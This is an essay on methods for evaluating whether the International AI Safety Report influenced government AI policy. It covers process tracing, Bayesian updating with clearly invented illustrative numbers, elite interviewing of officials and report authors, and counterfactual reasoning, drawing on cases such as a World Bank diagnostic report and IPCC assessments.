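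The evaluator also has to choose a cut-off date before the official's first contact with the assessment or its drafts. Planning for the Report's second edition began in February 2025, so papers from that autumn are too late for a ministry whose nominee sat on the advisory panel. Even papers from 2024 may reflect the interim report. To find a view that no edition could have affected, the evaluator has to use papers from before May 2024, or from 2023 for anyone who might have seen early drafts.

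The next task is to code each official's position on the specific feature in the claim. For compulsory testing, a simple scale might have four levels: opposes any tests, has no stated position, favours voluntary tests, and favours compulsory tests. The coders shouldn't know which officials later cited the Report, or they may find prior agreement wherever they expect it. They should also keep silence separate from opposition. A ministry that said nothing about testing in 2023 may never have considered it, and an assessment could most easily influence that kind of ministry.

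Surveys can provide a baseline for larger groups. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, each with about 500 officials, conducted before even the interim report appeared. Local officials have little say over frontier models, so these surveys would be most useful for studying how attitudes spread. *How new issues become polarized* is closer to what an evaluator needs because it combines a survey of American state legislators about AI with case studies of early AI laws, which makes it possible to compare what legislators thought with what they did.

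Officials' attitudes to scientists matter as well as their attitudes to AI. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among them, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Two officials with the same opinion on AI testing might therefore respond differently to a document whose main appeal is that many experts contributed to it.

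For future editions, evaluators could measure officials' prior views directly. In *How Do Policymakers Update*, Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers to assign probabilities to a range of possible effects of a programme, showed them new evidence and asked again. An evaluator could question officials in the same way shortly before the next edition of the Report and again afterwards, asking, for example, how often pre-release tests miss a dangerous capability. The answers would show which officials moved towards the Report's findings and how confident they had been. However, officials who agree to take part may be unusually open to evidence, and the questions themselves could prompt them to read a document they would otherwise have ignored.

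Even a careful measure of prior views will be cruder than the views themselves. In the example of the 60 ministries, the 30 that took frontier risks seriously would not all have been equally worried. The most worried would probably have been the most likely both to cite the Report and to act, so a small difference in action between citing and non-citing ministries in that group could still reflect prior views. The five ministries that were unconcerned in early 2023 but cited the Report anyway are more informative. If four of them had gone on to require tests, compared with five of the 25 unconcerned ministries that never cited it, prior concern could not easily explain the difference. Those four would be the best ministries to ask first for drafts.

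## Process tracing: testing each step from report to decision

An evaluator can use *process tracing* to work out what a ministry's drafts show. The method tests a causal claim within one case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. It suits claims about the Report because a country writes an AI strategy only every few years, so there are few similar cases to compare. In *Clearing the Fog*, Befani (2016) recommends the method for claims that research contributed to a policy, and points to its use in Uganda.

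### Writing out the chains

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) advises evaluators to start with a timeline and a few exploratory interviews, then write the claim as a chain of actions. Each link states who did what and gives the reason in a clause that begins with "because". The chain should cover only the key moments, especially those where something could have stopped the process.

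Take the earlier example of a national AI strategy whose drafters turned a promise to encourage tests into a duty, supposedly because of the Report's second edition. The chain might be:

1. In February 2026 a technical adviser reads the Report's evidence on testing, because the drafters have asked whether voluntary tests are working.
2. In March the adviser sends the drafters a two-page summary, because they have no time for the full document.
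3. In April the drafters replace "encourage" with "require", because the summary convinces them that developers won't test enough unless they have to.
4. In May the finance ministry accepts the change, because the country's testing institute can enforce it within its existing budget.

Process tracing has to test why the drafters acted as well as what they did. They might have read the summary in March but changed the word in April because a coalition partner told them to.

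The evaluator then writes out the rival causal chains in the same detail. In one, the coalition partner demands the duty, and the drafters cite the Report to make the duty look like a technical decision. In another, the drafters copy the duty from a foreign law. In a third, the ministry has wanted compulsory tests since 2025 but keeps them out of the January draft to avoid an early fight with developers.

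The next job is to list the traces that each step should have left.

| Step | Trace to expect if it happened | Trace that would be hard to explain otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser reads the evidence | The adviser had a copy by early March | Dated notes on the relevant pages |
| Adviser informs the drafters | An email or meeting in March | The summary, attached to an email to the team |
| Drafters change the text | "Encourage" in the January draft, "require" in April | A comment on the April draft that gives the summary as the reason |
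| Finance ministry agrees | A version of the text that it has cleared | A costing that mentions the institute's existing budget |

Each rival explanation also needs a list of the evidence we would expect if it were true. If the coalition partner demanded the policy, a letter or meeting minutes should record the demand. If the drafters copied another law, the draft should contain some of its phrasing. If the policy came from an older plan, that plan should appear in papers from 2025.

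After searching for these traces, the evaluator revises the chain. An email might show, for example, that the summary came from a think tank and the adviser only forwarded it. The revised chain will fit that email because the email prompted the revision, so the evaluator has to work out what else the chain implies and search again.

### Four tests of a trace

Some traces are much more informative than others. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests, adapted from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. Beach and Raimondo reach much the same categories by asking two questions about each trace. A trace is *need to find* if the step could hardly have happened without leaving it, and *love to find* if nothing else plausibly explains it.

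| Test | Need to find | Love to find | If found | If missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slight support | Slight doubt | A drafter attended a launch of the Report |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The claim survives | The claim fails | The Report's findings reached the drafters before they wrote the duty |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Strong support | Some doubt | A comment on the draft gives the Report's evidence as the reason |
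| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Strong support, and the rivals fail | The claim fails | A complete official log of the reasons for each change credits the Report |

Collier warns against applying the categories too rigidly, and Beach and Raimondo treat both qualities as matters of degree. Even a failed hoop test rarely rules out a claim entirely, because an official might have heard the findings in an unrecorded meeting.

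Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, assigns illustrative numbers to the tests. Her example is close to the Report's situation because it concerns a document from one organisation that may have influenced another's strategy. The last two columns show how each result would change the confidence of an evaluator who began at 50%.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if there was influence | Chance if there was none | 50% becomes, if found | 50% becomes, if missing |
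|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two documents broadly agree (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| They share a fair amount of identical text (smoking gun) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |
| The first organisation shared confidential drafts (straw in the wind) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 82% | 26% |

These numbers would need adjusting for the Report, because many ministries that ignored it will have had access to a draft through its advisory panel. If 60% of uninfluenced ministries had seen a draft, finding that a particular ministry had seen one would raise the probability that the Report influenced it from 50% to only 54%. Shared text is also weaker evidence if the Report took the words from a published study.

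### The World Bank's diagnostic report

Beach and Raimondo demonstrate the method on an evaluation by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, where Raimondo works. The evaluation concerned an unnamed middle-income country whose government was sensitive about outside intervention. Over four years, the Bank produced and promoted a diagnostic report on the country's development. A few years after the report was published, the government adopted a plan to reform its development model. The evaluators wanted to know whether the Bank's ideas had helped to shape the plan, and were rather sceptical at first.

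The evaluators' timeline covered protests, speeches, parliamentary decisions and reports by the Bank and others. An early obstacle was that politicians were discussing regional gaps in poverty but not the development model itself, even though growth was slowing. The evaluators found that an international comparison by the Bank had got the government's attention. The country ranked better than its neighbours when national wealth included intangible capital, which prompted the authorities to ask how to make better use of its people and institutions. They then asked the Bank for a diagnosis.

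While drafting the report, Bank staff asked national officials what their priorities were and what the government would refuse to hear. The evaluators theorized that these conversations made the report easier to accept and made some officials feel that the ideas were their own.

The authorities had also asked a domestic think tank for a report, which reached similar conclusions. Some early evidence suggested that the think tank's ideas had mattered more than the Bank's. This was a serious rival explanation because a government wary of foreign advice had good reason to prefer a domestic source.

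To find out who had the ideas first, the evaluators used the think tank's earlier publications as a baseline. They then compared early and late drafts of the Bank's report with the report the think tank wrote for the government, and recorded when each idea first appeared and whether it survived. Many ideas in the Bank's early drafts were missing from the think tank's older work but present in its report for the government.

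Bank staff said they had met the think tank's experts about once a month. In a brief written statement, the think tank confirmed that it had given feedback on one topic but was vague about the rest. The evaluators concluded that the think tank was a second route for the Bank's ideas, and that its standing as a trusted national voice may have made those ideas more persuasive. They found no evidence for one of their reasons, that the think tank's experts had come to see the ideas as their own.

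The evaluators did not expect the head of state to credit the Bank with anything. But they found an official speech in which the head of state cited the Bank to justify a change of direction and described in detail some of the problems it had identified. They took this as strong confirmation that the Bank's ideas were being heard at the highest level.

The details of the speech make it likely that someone close to the head of state knew the Bank's analysis. But the citation could have been symbolic, so the speech doesn't show that the analysis changed anyone's mind.

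The evaluators never managed to interview the head of state's advisers, who could have settled this. They therefore had no direct evidence that the advisers had read the diagnostic report or used it for the speech, and relied on indirect evidence instead. Bank staff said they had met these advisers. Official documents framed the country's problems as the Bank had earlier, and the evaluators found no similar framing in any other published report. They also found specific wording and combinations of ideas in the final reform plan that pointed to the Bank's report.

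The evaluators concluded that the Bank had "very probably" influenced the reforms in the way they had theorised. On their scale, that means about 80%, though they recommend leaving such numbers out of final evaluation reports unless the evidence can be meaningfully quantified.

That verdict is a little too favorable. The evaluators worked for the Bank, most of the interview evidence came from its staff, and they picked the case because it looked like a success. Outsiders can't check the documents without knowing the country. The best evidence is the order in which the ideas appeared, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. An evaluator of the Report could make the same comparison, but would need the Report's drafts as well as the ministry's.

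### Updating a probability

A phrase such as "very probably" doesn't tell readers how much each piece of evidence contributed. Bayes' rule does, and Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to apply it to a single case:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. *Prior odds* are the odds before the evaluator considers a piece of evidence, and *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To estimate it, the evaluator asks how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how surprising it would be if the claim were false.

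Suppose a bill requires AI developers to publish the results of failed safety tests. An evaluator is testing the claim that an assessment contributed to the bill because the drafters took this measure from it. The evaluator initially gives the claim a 25% probability of being true, because several other sources had proposed similar measures.

The evaluator then finds that the bill and the assessment share a distinctive phrase. If the assessment supplied the measure, the chance of this is perhaps only 0.40, since lawyers usually rewrite what they borrow. If it didn't, the chance is perhaps 0.05. Next, the evaluator finds that a minister proposed the same measure in other words before the assessment existed. The chance of this is 0.60 if the measure came from elsewhere. It is 0.20 if the assessment supplied the measure, because the ministry could have dropped the idea and returned to it after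 reading the assessment.

| Evidence | If the assessment contributed | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Distinctive shared wording | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Earlier ministerial speech | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

An evaluator who stopped after finding the shared wording would have reported that influence was probable. The order of the discoveries does not affect the final figure. Finding the speech first would have lowered the probability to 10%, and the shared wording would then have raised it to the same 47%.

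The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. If the evaluator already knew whether the assessment had contributed, learning about the speech would not change the chance of finding the shared wording. This could easily be false, because a ministry that already wanted the measure might borrow a phrase from a respected assessment to defend it. If, given the speech, the chance of shared wording without any contribution from the assessment is 0.15 rather than 0.05, the final probability is 23%, slightly below where the evaluator started.

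Another problem is that "the assessment did not contribute" covers several different explanations of a decision. Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing the claim with specific rivals, and their example shows why. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the removal of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield had argued that it did so because the president publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government sources told her that the right had blocked the same change several times before.

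Fairfield and Charman judge this evidence about 1,000 times more likely under her explanation than under the rival explanation that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, because those institutions had been the same on the earlier occasions. They judge it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under the rival explanation that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005, so no single likelihood ratio describes both comparisons.

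In the invented case, suppose the measure could also have come from the ministry's own earlier thinking or from a foreign law. The figures below average 0.05 and 0.60, as before.

| Source of the measure | Starting probability | Chance of shared wording | Chance of earlier speech | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment | 25% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 55% |
| The ministry's earlier thinking | 50% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 33% |
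| A foreign law | 25% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 12% |

The probability that the assessment led to the decision rises from 47% to 55% because neither rival explanation accounts well for both discoveries. The ministry's earlier thinking explains the speech but not the wording. This didn't show in the first calculation, which treated the two rivals as one.

### Whether invented numbers help

The obvious objection is that the evaluator made up the numbers, because nobody knows whether officials would come up with a given phrase by chance one time in 20 or one time in 50.

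Fairfield and Charman concede that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into precise probabilities, and that numbers may only disguise vague judgements. The method is also slow. Their written analysis of the Chilean case was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

Fairfield and Charman still see good reasons to use numbers in some cases. Assigning a probability to every explanation makes it harder to consider only the preferred one, and it helps people find exactly where they disagree. For example, a critic of the 47% figure can accept the starting point and the treatment of the speech but dispute the 0.05. Fairfield and Charman also varied their own figures and found that, to reject their conclusion, a sceptic would have to start from an extreme view or consider the evidence much weaker than they did.

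The result in the invented case is far less stable. In the first calculation, the final probability falls from 47% to 31% if the chance of coincidental wording is 0.10 instead of 0.05, and rises to 69% if that chance is 0.02. Fairfield and Charman warn that such instability is likely when the evidence conflicts, which is also when people most want a calculation to settle the matter.

In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) argues that Bayesian process tracing currently introduces more bias than it corrects in many respects. In *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021), Bennett, Charman and Fairfield defend the approach and try to clarify how it handles rival explanations. Even Fairfield and Charman's earlier article doesn't propose a full calculation for every case.

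The objection is a good reason not to publish "47%" as a finding, but the evaluator can still use the calculation to decide what to investigate next. The result depends heavily on how common the phrase was, so the evaluator could search 200 AI policy documents from before the assessment. If 20 of them contain the phrase, 0.10 is a better guess than 0.05 because it rests on a count.

Where no such count is possible, Befani suggests using a range and calculating the result at both extremes. A range of 0.02 to 0.10 for coincidental wording gives a final range of 31% to 69%, so the evidence wouldn't settle whether the assessment contributed.

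Researchers also haven't agreed on the point at which evidence becomes decisive. Fairfield and Charman suggest a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Befani considers this far too strict, since she equates the usual 95% standard in quantitative social science with a ratio of 19. The shared wording in the invented case has a ratio of 8, which is below both thresholds.

### Common mistakes

Evaluators often test only the chain they hope to confirm. Befani describes an evaluator who studies a ministry's contacts with one organisation closely and neglects its contacts with several others. Someone evaluating the Report might request every email that mentions it, but none about the foreign law or the coalition partner. The search would turn up evidence of the Report's influence even if the law or the partner had mattered more. The evaluator should send the same kinds of request about each serious rival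 explanation and record how much time they spent on each.

Bias can also affect the probability estimates. People who favour a claim tend to underestimate how often supporting evidence would turn up by coincidence, so they give too much weight to what they find. Befani adds that they underestimate how reliably real influence would leave traces, which leads them to discount a failed search. One remedy is to ask someone who doubts the claim to estimate the probabilities before seeing the results.

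Counting dependent evidence more than once can make a weak case look strong. Suppose the probability that an official gives a particular account is 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false. One such account raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%. Befani calculates that six independent accounts would raise it to 92%, and ten to more than 98%. But if all ten officials heard the story at the same briefing, their accounts may be worth little more than one, and confidence should then stay close to 60%.

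A press release, a minister's speech and a newspaper article that all credit the Report may come from one press officer, so they may not be independent evidence. In Fairfield and Charman's work on Chile, a finance ministry official and the former president gave similar accounts of why the political right had conceded. Fairfield and Charman counted these accounts as one piece of evidence because the two men had probably discussed the matter at length.

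A chain can also look stronger than it is when an evaluator rates each step separately. If four independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The steps in a real case usually support each other to some extent, so the true figure may be higher, but the whole chain can still be less certain than any single step.

Beach and Raimondo distinguish between evidence that doesn't exist and evidence that an evaluator can't get. Only the first counts strongly against a claim, and only if the step should have left a record. Suppose officials who used an assessment would have written a covering note 80% of the time, and officials who didn't would never have written one. Suppose also that the evaluator starts with a 25% probability that officials used the assessment. If the evaluator searches the ministry's complete files and finds no note, that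 probability falls to about 6%. If the ministry releases only a quarter of such notes, finding none lowers it only to about 21%.

Supporters of an assessment can use secrecy to explain away every gap in the evidence. Before searching, the evaluator should therefore decide which records ought to exist and how likely the ministry is to release them, based on its filing rules and its responses to requests about other policies. If the files are closed, someone who worked on the policy draft may remember whether a relevant note ever existed.

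## Interviewing officials and report authors

An *elite interview* is a research interview with someone who took part in a decision or watched it closely. Interviews can reveal facts that ministries seldom write down, such as who read the summary of the Report, which options the drafters dropped before the January draft, and what the minister's adviser told the finance ministry in private.

For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state on AI policy. They say such documents rarely record the limits on officials' decisions. One member told them that some commitments in the state's AI roadmap moved slowly because the people carrying them out were already overwhelmed.

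Interviews can also help explain citations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 American federal rules. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. An official who worked on one of those rules might remember whether anyone seriously considered a particular comment.

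### Whom to interview

Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues against choosing interviewees at random when the aim is to reconstruct a decision. A random sample of a ministry's staff could easily miss the two people who wrote a policy clause. The evaluator needs to interview the people who were most involved, and can look for them by position, reputation or referral.

To choose interviewees by post, the evaluator lists everyone whose job gave them a part in the decision. For the national AI strategy in the earlier example, the list would include the drafters, the technical adviser, the finance official who cleared the text and the coalition partner's negotiator. Writing the list before talking to anyone makes it harder to end up with only friendly witnesses.

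The contributors' page of the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is a partial list of people to interview. The government-nominated advisers it lists include Canada's chief science adviser and a member of the Dutch government's scientific council. They may have used the Report, but they also helped to produce it, so their accounts need checking against those of colleagues who didn't. Other nominees, such as Japan's, who works for Sony, may never have seen a ministry's draft policy.

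Researchers can choose interviewees by reputation, asking people who followed the decision to name those whose views mattered most. This can identify a retired official whom the minister phones for advice. It also favours famous people, and Bengio's name would probably come up in many countries whether or not he had affected the decision.

Referral (or "snowball") sampling means asking each interviewee to suggest others. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of how to govern AI-generated media, found its ten policymakers this way. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recruited 12 technical and policy specialists through its researchers' own networks. Both methods are reasonable for learning what problems specialists face, but they're risky in a study of influence, because AI safety researchers tend to know the officials who read AI safety research. An evaluator who relies on referrals should start with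 several people who disagree with one another.

Opponents of the policy are also worth interviewing. A lobbyist who fought compulsory tests will remember which arguments ministers used against her, and she has no stake in making the Report look good. She might still exaggerate its role to make the policy look like the work of unelected scientists.

Officials who ignored the Report are harder to find because they leave no record of using it. Attendance lists from briefings can help identify them. If a ministry sent someone to a briefing and changed nothing, that person can say whether the findings came too late, were too general or were already known to the ministry. If a ministry that ignored the Report adopted the same duty to test, its officials can explain where the idea came from.

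The evaluator can stop when new interviewees add no new steps, explanations or names. Since the sample isn't random, the evaluator can't generalize from "eight out of ten officials credited the Report" to all officials. The evaluator should also list important people who never gave an interview, such as the head of state's advisers in the World Bank case.

### When to interview, and on what terms

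Officials remember a decision best soon afterwards, but they may still be defending it. After they leave their posts, they can usually speak more freely but remember less. For an important claim, it is worth interviewing the main people twice, first briefly within about three months of the decision to establish who did what, then at greater length after they change jobs or the government changes.

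The two rounds of interviews should involve the same people if possible. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed five council members before North Carolina released its roadmap in July 2026 and four others around or after the release. They treated the interviews as evidence about the council as a whole. Because each round involved different people, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in the answers came from the roadmap's release or from the choice of interviewees.

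The evaluator and the official should agree on confidentiality before the interview. An official may speak on the record, allow quotations attributed to "a finance ministry official", or let the evaluator use the information without quoting it. Some officials will only speak off the record, which can still be useful if they mention a document that the evaluator can request.

Anonymity makes people more candid but makes their evidence harder to judge. Gaikwad and colleagues used pseudonyms, left out the members' roles and removed even the pseudonym from the most specific accounts. They had good reason to, since the nine interviewees came from a council whose membership is public. But readers can't tell whether two of the accounts without pseudonyms came from the same person, or whether the speaker was in a position to know. The problem is just as serious for the Report's advisory panel, where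 naming the country identifies the adviser. One solution is to describe the interviewee's access instead of their job, for example "someone who attended the March drafting meeting".

### Asking about the decision first

An interview about the testing clause in the national AI strategy might use these questions, in this order:

1. When did you start working on the clause, and what did it say then?
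2. What other options did the team consider, and why did you drop them?
3. What happened between January and April that led you to replace "encourage" with "require"?
4. What did you know about whether voluntary tests were working, and how did you find out?
5. Who argued against the change, and how would they describe what happened?
6. Did any international reports come up, and who raised them?
7. Have you read any of the International AI Safety Report? What do you remember from it, and did it affect the clause?

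The official can bring up the Report unprompted in any of the first five answers. Question 6 hints at it, and question 7 names it. The evaluator should record when the Report first came up and who mentioned it.

Starting with question 7 would inflate the Report's apparent influence. People recognise a title more easily than they recall one, so an official who once skimmed the summary may sincerely say that she used the Report. She also learns from the question what interests the interviewer, and may want to be helpful. Having called the Report useful, she will probably tell the rest of the story to match, and may never mention the coalition partner's demands.

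The order of the questions can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of officials whom the Report influenced would name it unprompted, compared with 10% of the others. If the evaluator starts with a 25% probability that the Report influenced an official, an unprompted mention raises it to 67%. Suppose also that 95% of the influenced officials and 60% of the others would say they had used the Report if asked directly. A "yes" to that question would raise the probability from 25% to only about 35%.

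The invitation can reveal the interest in the Report too early. If it comes from the Report's secretariat, or mentions the Report in its subject line, the official will arrive with examples of its influence ready. The interviewer can instead say, honestly, that the study looks at the sources of the policy, including domestic and international research, and explain the interest in the Report at the end of the interview.

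Interviewers also need to avoid the Report's vocabulary. If they ask an official how her team dealt with the "evidence dilemma", she may repeat the phrase, and it will look as if the Report had shaped her thinking.

### Tracing forward and tracing backward

This sequence works backward from a decision to its causes. An evaluator can also work forward by asking the Report's authors and advisers whom they briefed, then asking those people what they did with the findings.

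Forward tracing is good at finding uses nobody would have thought to look for, such as a change in a procurement guide. But it follows only the Report's own influence, so it can't show how much the Report mattered compared with an election or a foreign law. It also tends to miss decisions the Report could have affected but didn't.

Backward tracing examines the Report alongside the other causes of a policy change. Its main weakness is that it can miss conceptual use, because officials often forget where they first came across an idea. They may also name the last document they read, even if its argument came from the Report.

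It makes sense to trace forward from the Report first, to find decisions worth studying, and then backward from each one. The evaluator should also trace backward from one or two similar decisions that the Report's authors never mentioned. If officials describe the same causes for those decisions, the Report probably mattered less than its authors believe.

### Why honest people give misleading accounts

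The political scientist Jeffrey Berry warned in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that interviewees have no obligation to be objective and have their own purposes in talking to a researcher. Many will also mislead an evaluator without meaning to.

Report authors tend to overstate their influence. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has said that carbon pricing entered the political mainstream "in great part" because of the IPCC's assessments, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. He may be right, but authors mostly hear from officials who read their work, and seldom from those who got the same idea elsewhere. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment, so the idea clearly had other sources.

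Interviewers can check an author's account by asking for a decision, a date and the name of an official, then putting the seven questions to that official without saying who suggested her. Berry also recommended asking people to criticise their own case. An author is a more useful witness if they can explain why a sceptic would doubt the Report's influence.

Officials like to present their decisions as based on evidence, which makes the Report look more influential than it was. The evaluator can ask an official which finding mattered, what she would have written if it had been the opposite, and which evidence she set aside. An official who remembers only that the Report was "very helpful" probably didn't rely on it much.

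Officials like to claim ideas as their own, which hides the influence of assessments. A minister may sincerely remember coming up with compulsory AI testing herself, when her adviser had put the idea in a briefing a week earlier. The staff who prepare a minister's papers are usually better witnesses to where an idea came from than the minister is, especially if they have kept dated drafts.

The order of events is one of the first things people forget. Asking whether a meeting came before or after an election or a summit works better than asking for its date. The evaluator can bring documents, but should show them only after the official has told the story unaided, because she may otherwise build her account around them. If a claim depends on which of two events came first, and no document shows which, the evaluator should treat the order as unknown.

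Colleagues who talk about a decision for months end up telling the same story about it. After the release of North Carolina's roadmap, a council member told Gaikwad and colleagues that "everybody felt that way" about needing public trust to move forward. This is good evidence of what that member thought but weak evidence of what the others thought, especially since the roadmap was already public. For each important claim, the interviewer should ask, "Were you there, or did someone tell you?" The interviewer should also talk to people from different offices, who are less likely to have learned the same version.

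### The 2017 study of two environmental assessments

*Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) examines two assessments of the kind that inspired the Report: the UN Environment Programme's fifth Global Environment Outlook (2012) and the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation (ways to limit climate change). It uses participants' perceptions to work out how an assessment changes who talks to whom, and therefore which ideas spread.

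They found that the assessments could affect international negotiations by bringing officials into the discussion or keeping them there, and by giving them a scientific basis for negotiating. Participants also learned from the process and then spread the findings in their own countries in a form that suited local debates. The assessments could also revive public interest in a problem, which gave people inside and outside government arguments for challenging or strengthening an existing policy.

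*The Future of Global Environmental Assessment Making* (2014), a preliminary report from a related project, drew on interviews with 82 people between August 2013 and July 2014. The interviews were mostly by phone or Skype and lasted 55 minutes on average. At least 56 of the interviewees had worked on the fifth Outlook. The 2017 article may draw on a different set of interviews.

The preliminary report identifies the assessments' own authors as especially important in bringing findings into policy debates. It also credits the fifth Outlook with contributing topics to the discussions before the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012 and to the work that led to the Sustainable Development Goals. Many interviewees admitted that too little money for outreach had limited the Outlook's effect, which is also an argument for a larger budget.

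The researchers had unusually good access because they were partly insiders. The UN Environment Programme, which produces the Outlook, helped start the project. One team member had worked on the fifth Outlook, and Flachsland had contributed to the IPCC report. Edenhofer directed the institute that ran the project with the UN. Most of the interviewees had also given up time to take part in the assessments, so they would naturally hope that the work had mattered.

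For these reasons, the two studies are better evidence about how assessments might influence policy than about how often they do. The interviews for the preliminary report also ended about three months after the IPCC published its mitigation report, too early to learn much about that report's effect on laws. An evaluator of the Report can still use the findings to decide where to look. For instance, if advisers take findings back to their home countries, the evaluator should interview both the adviser and the drafter who is said to have listened.

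### What AI officials have told interviewers

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an interview study of how AI officials used the Report. *More than Marketing* (2024) is the closest to a study of which evidence they rely on. The researchers interviewed 19 people in academia, policy and industry about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to judge whether one model was better than another, but those who worked on policy or products often found them insufficient for decisions about using AI in the real world.

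An evaluator of the Report could ask whether officials who find benchmark scores hard to use value an assessment that explains what the scores mean, or distrust the parts that rely on them. The study doesn't show which, and policy was only one of the three fields its interviewees came from.

The North Carolina study has a smaller sample but focuses on a single policy. Gaikwad and colleagues chose council members from all four subcommittees and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes. Members gave four reasons why the state's roadmap was broad, short-term and advisory: AI was coming whether people liked it or not, the states that organised first would win, the technology was too uncertain for a ten-year plan, and the government needed the public's trust before it could do more.

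None of these reasons is a specific scientific finding about risk, although an assessment could have reinforced the point about uncertainty. Gaikwad and colleagues were studying how members made decisions, not which evidence they used, so the absence of any particular report from this list is weak evidence that the report had no influence. An evaluator can still test these reasons elsewhere as rival explanations. For example, competition between states could produce many AI policies shortly after an edition of the Report is published, even if no official has read it.

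The interviews also show why one interviewee isn't enough. One council member described companies as "begging for guardrails", while another warned that the largest AI developers had enormous influence and their own interests. All nine interviewees sat on a body that can only advise, and one pointed out that the roadmap contains recommendations but the budget contains mandates, so a study of influence would also need to include the people who write the budget.

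American federal agencies would be a good place to study the Report's own influence. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others had sent to agencies on 40 AI policy matters, and recorded the evidence each comment cited. They can't tell what effect those citations had on regulators, and they suggest that other researchers study how regulators use evidence. An interviewer could pick a case in which some comments cited the Report, put the seven questions to the officials who handled it, and compare what they remember with the comments they received.

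## Asking what would have happened without the assessment

Drafts, emails and interviews can show that officials used an assessment. Whether it changed the policy also depends on what those officials would have done without it, which nobody can observe. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) argues that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to estimate what would have happened. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or find real cases in which it was missing. An evaluator of the Report needs both methods, because it is easy to imagine a history that suits one's own view, and no two countries are exactly alike.

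### Removing only the assessment

"Without the Report" could mean that the UK never commissioned it, that it came out six months late, or that one ministry never received a copy. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, uses the 1914 murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to show why such details matter. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently if the gunman had never fired than if he had missed the archduke and killed his wife. A funder of the Report wants to know what would have happened if nobody had written it. An evaluator studying one ministry usually needs to consider a smaller change, in which the Report exists but the ministry's adviser never opens it.

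Levy's rules for these exercises build on a set that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published in 1996. One of them, the *minimal-rewrite rule*, is to change as little of real history as possible. Changing a few disputed ballots in Florida would be enough to make Al Gore president in 2003, so historians can sensibly ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. But making the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would change so much else that nobody could say which change had prevented the Cold War.

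The evaluator therefore needs a plausible scenario in which the Report doesn't exist. For example, the governments at Bletchley might have failed to agree on a shared review, or ministers might have given the money to the AI Safety Institute instead. A scenario in which British ministers took no interest in AI safety wouldn't work, because it would remove the Institute as well as the Report, and the loss of either could explain a difference in policy.

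The facts that stay the same must also be compatible with the change. Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls this condition *cotenability*. Levy gives the example of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who tried to work out how the American economy would have grown without railways. Fogel assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could have built railways too. An evaluator could make the same kind of mistake by removing the Report and assuming that Bengio's other work would have stayed the same. If he had not been chairing the Report, he would probably have advised governments in some other way.

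Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet this condition more easily than big ones such as nationalism. The Report is a small cause as a document, but a much bigger one if we include the meetings between its experts and the governments' nominees, because removing the meetings also removes whatever the participants learned from one another.

The evaluator imagines events without the Report, then says what would have happened and why. Each step should rest on a pattern that has held elsewhere, because a reason made up for this case could support any outcome. The predicted chain of events should also be short. Levy points out that a longer chain gives other events more chances to break it. An evaluator might be able to defend a claim about the wording of a bill in 2026, but not one about how safe AI will be in 2035.

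If one event hadn't happened, another could still have led to the same outcome. In 1965 an attack on an American base at Pleiku became a reason for escalating the war in Vietnam, but Levy quotes the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy as saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." Sometimes people deliberately find a substitute. A minister who wanted compulsory tests but had no Report to cite would have asked her staff for something else.

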